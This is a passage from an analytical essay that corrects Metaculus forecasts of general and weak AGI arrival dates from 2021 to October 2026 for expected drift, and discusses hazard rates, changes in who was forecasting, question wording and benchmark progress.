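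The next table applies three assumed drifts to each period. A drift of 0.5 years per year corresponds to a hazard that doubles by the median date, a drift of 1 to a constant hazard, and a drift of 2 to a hazard that halves. All figures are in years, and a minus sign means earlier. The 2021 row uses the slope estimated above.

| Question and period | Time elapsed | Observed revision | Net, drift 0.5 | Net, drift 1 | Net, drift 2 |
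|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2021 | 1 | about +4 | +3.5 | +3 | +2 |
| General, spring 2022 to spring 2023 | 1 | −25.7 | −26.2 | −26.7 | −27.7 |
| Weak, same period | 1 | −16.8 | −17.3 | −17.8 | −18.8 |
| General, spring 2023 to Aug 2025 | 2.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −4.0 |
| Weak, same period | 2.4 | +1.3 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −3.5 |
| General, Aug 2025 to Jul 2026 | 0.90 | +0.25 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −1.55 |
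| Weak, same period | 0.90 | +1.35 | +0.90 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| General, Jul to Oct 2026 | 0.25 | −1.93 | −2.06 | −2.18 | −2.43 |
| Weak, same period | 0.25 | −0.97 | −1.10 | −1.22 | −1.47 |

### General AI from August 2025 to July 2026

The general-AI median moved three months later in these eleven months. All three assumed drifts predict a larger move than that, so removing the drift leaves a net revision towards earlier AGI. The net revision would be zero only if the drift were about 0.28, which requires the hazard at the median date to be more than three times its 2025 level.

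The published quartiles instead imply a hazard that falls over time. In August 2025 the community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 November 2027, an average hazard of 12.8% per year. Between the median and the upper quartile, the average was 7.4% per year. With these hazards, the median should move about 1.7 years later for each year that AGI does not arrive. After removing that drift, the net revision up to July was about 1.3 years earlier.

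The June reading includes quartiles, so we can apply the same correction to the whole distribution. The third column of the next table shows how far each date should have moved over those ten months if forecasters had learned only that AGI had not arrived.

| Percentile | Observed revision | From waiting alone | Net revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 1.3 years later | 1.2 years later | 0.1 years later |
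| Median | 0.6 later | 1.4 later | 0.8 earlier |
| Upper quartile | 0.5 earlier | at least 1.4 later | at least 1.9 earlier |

The lower quartile moved later by almost exactly the amount expected just from AGI not having arrived. The upper quartile should have moved well over a year later but moved half a year earlier. So the community seems to have lost confidence in very late dates without becoming more confident that AGI will arrive in the next few years. This change isn't visible in the published median, which moved seven months later.

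The drift calculated from the quartiles could be too large if the crowd forecast included old forecasts. Suppose that in August 2025, 10 of the 25 percentage points of probability before November 2027 were on dates that had already passed. The hazard for the remaining time would then be about 8% a year, and the drift about one year per year. With that drift removed, the forecast would still have moved roughly eight months earlier by July.

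The choice of starting date matters more. In about February 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was 4 April 2030. By August it had moved 2.3 years later, and waiting alone explains at most about one year of that. Between February 2025 and July 2026, less than a year and a half, the median moved 2.5 years later, which implies unfavourable news if the drift is one. Starting in October 2025, when the median was June 2033, gives a net revision of about a year earlier by June 2026. Most of the unfavourable news came in the first half of 2025, so an analysis that starts in August 2025 leaves it out.

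Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results over eighteen months and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected slower progress. His own forecast, more optimistic than most, was that AI would solve 32% of the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. This independent evidence fits a net revision towards earlier AGI better than an unchanged or worsening outlook. But a system also has to build the model car to count as general AI, and mathematics scores are weak evidence of how soon robots will manage that.

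### Weak AI and the dates already past

From August 2025 to July 2026, the weak-AI median moved later by about 1.5 years per year. With a constant hazard, this is a net revision towards a later date, while the general-AI date had a net revision towards an earlier one. It would be odd for the same news to make forecasters expect the easier system later and the harder one sooner.

The quartiles suggest an explanation. At the end of August 2025, the community's lower quartile for weak AI was 9 January 2026, only 131 days away. If the 25% probability of arrival by that date was all on future dates, the hazard was about 80% per year, and a short wait without weak AI should have moved the median much later.

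The August forecast put between 34% and 38% of its probability on dates before 20 June 2026, depending on how one interpolates between the quartiles. Removing that part leaves a median of around May 2029. The published June median was 23 June 2028. With the expected drift removed, the forecast therefore moved about eleven months earlier, although the published median moved several months later.

However, that conclusion assumes the June forecast put no probability on dates that had already passed. If old forecasts had left 10% of the probability on those dates, the corrected June median would be the 55th percentile of the June forecast, around the start of 2029, and most of the apparent good news would disappear. At about 15%, all of it would disappear, and at 20% the news would be bad.

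Metaculus's forecast on 26 October 2026 had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, so about 27% of its probability was on dates that had already passed. Removing that probability moves the median from September 2027 to between March and November 2028. Updating the August 2025 distribution only for AGI not having arrived would have put the median around November 2029, so with the expected drift removed, the forecast still moved at least a year earlier.

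But forecasters may have good reason to put probability on those past dates. The question resolves to the first public description of a system that later turns out to qualify, so someone who thinks an existing model already meets the criteria should put some probability on 2025 or 2026. Removing that probability would discard a real opinion. And if nobody can tell whether weak AI has arrived, the expected drift could be as low as zero. The median moved four and a half months later between August 2025 and October 2026, and with zero drift that whole move would be unfavourable news.

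The wording makes such disputes likely. Developers train large models on vast amounts of internet text, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams. A system could therefore meet every other condition and still fail the SAT one, unless someone trains a version without the exams. The game condition also depends partly on whether a company chooses to run the test. A forecaster might move the weak-AI date later because nobody seems interested in a demonstration, even while raising their estimate of what AI can do.

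For weak AI, the net revision from August 2025 to October 2026 could be anywhere from about two years earlier to almost half a year later. This is less of a problem for the general question, because an AI that can autonomously assemble a model car is easier to recognise, and the forecast's lower quartile was still seventeen months away in October.

### Whether the crowd or the criteria changed

Metaculus had 1,499 forecasters on the general question in about February 2025 and 1,741 in August. One version of the site's weighting gave half the total weight to the newest 54 of 1,600 forecasts, so the 242 newcomers could have moved the median 2.3 years later even if none of the earlier forecasters had changed their minds. Metaculus's totals don't show whether that happened, but it is a serious alternative to the explanation that progress disappointed people in those six months.

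Newcomers are a weaker explanation for the fall in late 2026. Metaculus listed about 1,900 forecasters on the general question in both June and October, so fewer than a hundred joined in between. But existing members seem to have become more active, since the weak question gained 65 comments in those four months, compared with 52 in the previous eight. If many people were updating forecasts they had neglected, overdue drift would have hidden part of their reaction to the news.

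The altered knowledge test can't explain why the general-AI date moved later in 2025, because an easier question should have an earlier date. It also can't explain the drop in the date after July 2026, since Metaculus had made the change by February. A large difference in definition can matter much more. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also note that rewording a question while keeping the same definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

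The two Metaculus dates aren't always consistent with each other either. In October 2025, the median forecast on a third question was 32.8 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives July 2030, almost three years before the median for general AI, although a superintelligence should be able to pass the general test. A commenter had noticed the same inconsistency in 2023. By October 2026 the difference had shrunk to ten months. Medians needn't add up exactly, and only about 350 people answered the third question, so each group's forecasts may be reasonable. But the drift formulas describe a single forecaster with a consistent distribution, while Metaculus combines forecasts from hundreds of people who may interpret the questions differently.

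### The fall after July 2026

Between late July and late October 2026, the general-AI median moved almost two years earlier and the weak-AI median almost one. For general AI, removing even a drift of two years per year increases the observed revision by only about 25%. As in 2022, the news was clearly favourable. Todd reports that FrontierMath scores reached 94% by September, more than three years ahead of his forecast. He also reports that an AI appeared to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems that month, though mathematicians had not yet confirmed the result. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve such a problem until about 2054.

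Some of that evidence was available before July. By the end of 2025, FrontierMath scores were already above the 32% that Todd had forecast for the end of 2026, so the community may have been slow to respond. But we can't tell from the published dates whether it was responding slowly to the 2025 results or promptly to those of September. Zvi recounts that in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, several other forecasters moved their dates much earlier. That report came too late to affect the October medians.

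The October quartiles imply a hazard of about 20% per year until March 2028 and 12% per year between the median and the upper quartile. If general AI has not arrived by October 2027 and the community has learned nothing else, its median should then be around August 2032, though it could be anywhere from late 2031 to the end of 2032 depending on how the rest of the distribution is filled in. If the median is still November 2030, the community will have moved its forecast one to two years earlier over the year, after removing the expected drift.
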